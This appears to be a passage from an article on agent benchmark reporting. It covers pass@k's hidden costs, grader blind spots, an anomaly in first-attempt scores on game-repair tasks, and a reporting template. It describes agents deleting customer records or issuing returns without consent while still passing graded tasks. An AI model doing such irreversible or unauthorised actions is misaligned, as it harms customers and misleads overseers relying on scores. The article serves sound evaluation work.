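A score that used the grader to pick among attempts does not predict how a product without a grader will perform. For example, a developer who advertised Kimi K2.6's pass@3 on command-line tasks would overstate what the agent achieves with its selector by almost 7 points. The same error is harder to spot when developers tune a selector on the test tasks, because the grader's results have already shaped how the selector chooses.

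Leaving out the cost of extra attempts makes pass@k look free. Suppose an agent stops at its first success and makes at most k attempts. The average number of attempts per task is

- k − (pass@1 + pass@2 + … + pass@(k−1))

Based on *SWE-agent*'s published curve, a limit of five attempts per task results in an average of 4.0 attempts. The three extra attempts raise the share of tasks solved from 17.9% to 31.3%, so each additional solved task takes about 22 attempts, compared with 5.6 per solved task when each task gets one attempt.

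Agents can also differ far more in efficiency than in success rate. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 105 software tasks in which the agent can edit the code and operate the running program. Averaged over four types of software, GPT-6-Astra succeeded on 59.9% of first attempts and Claude-Fable-5 on 39.9%. But Astra needed 7.2 minutes of work per success and Fable needed 35.9. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard shows differences in efficiency by plotting each agent's accuracy against its token cost.

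The most serious omission is damage that a later success can't undo. A benchmark restores the environment before each attempt, so if the second attempt deletes the customer's records and the third succeeds, pass@3 counts the task as solved. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, does irreversible harm with probability h, and otherwise fails harmlessly. If the agent stops at the first success or harm, its chance of succeeding within k attempts is

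- [p / (p + h)] × [1 − (1 − p − h)^k]

If each attempt has a p = 30% chance of success and an h = 5% chance of doing harm, an agent that makes up to five attempts and stops at the first success or harm will succeed 76% of the time and do harm 13% of the time. Pass@5 would be 83% and would not count the harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* similarly keeps safety out of its overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

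The grader may miss the harm even in a single attempt. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass one of their tasks even if it breaks the shop's rules by issuing a return without the customer's explicit consent.

### One agent on 29 game repairs

*CUA-SWE* also shows how much the gap can depend on which attempts go into pass@1. In its 29 game tasks, the agent must repair faults in 12 games, such as a counter that jumps from 0 to 2 when the player collects one item. GPT-6-Astra made three attempts at each task, each from a fresh copy.

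Wang and colleagues use the first attempt as pass@1 in their main results. Astra solved 11 tasks on that attempt and 18 within three. In an appendix they also average all three attempts and give the number of successes per task:

| Successes in three attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 11 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

These counts add up to 44 successes in 87 attempts.

| | First attempt as pass@1 | All three attempts |
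|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 37.9% | 50.6% |
| pass@3 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Gap at k = 3 | 24.1 points | 11.5 points |
| pass^3 | 34.5% | 34.5% |

Pooling halves the gap. It is normally the better method because it uses all the data. Resampling the tasks gives an interval of about ±7 points for the pooled gap.

However, all three models that made repeated attempts scored lower on the first attempt than on average across three attempts: Astra scored 37.9% against 50.6%, GPT-5.6-Sol 10.3% against 20.7%, and Claude-Fable-5 17.2% against 27.6%. On 24 model-task pairs, some attempts succeeded and others failed. If the order of attempts made no difference, the first attempt should have succeeded on about 14 of these pairs. It succeeded on 4, which would happen by chance about once in 32,000 times.

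Wang and colleagues used the same tasks and tests in all three rounds, so the cause is unclear. Something else may have changed, such as the model's servers or the software around it. The 36 web tasks show no such pattern.

If the first round did run under different conditions, even the pooled gap is too large. The published totals imply that Astra's second and third attempts had different outcomes on either one task or three. The gap at k = 2 from those two rounds is 1.7 or 5.2 points, compared with 9.2 points from all three. Astra may either always succeed or always fail on nearly all of these tasks, but a reader who saw only 37.9% and 62.1% would conclude that its results often vary between attempts.

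### A template for reports

Readers can calculate pass@1, pass@k and pass^k for any k up to n from the number of successes on each task, which takes little space to report. Scores for each round are also worth reporting, since a problem like the one in the game tasks is visible only in them.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Number and source, and any tasks removed, with the reason |
| n | Attempts per task, fixed in advance, and any attempts excluded |
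| k | The value used, and why it suits the decision |
| T | Limit on steps, tokens or time, and the share of attempts that reached it |
| Temperature | The value for each model, with other sampling settings such as top-p |
| Scaffold | Name and version, with the exact model version and the dates of the runs |
| Grader error | Estimated rates of false passes and false failures, and how many attempts someone read |
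| pass@1 | Average over all n attempts, and the score for each round |
| pass@k | The estimate from the same attempts, and selected accuracy if the system has a selector |
| pass^k | The estimate from the same attempts |
| Intervals | 95% intervals for each rate and for the gap, from resampling tasks |
| Cost per attempt | Money or time, including any selector |
| Irreversible actions | How many attempts took one, including attempts that passed |
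| Successes per task | Number of tasks with 0, 1, 2, … n successes |
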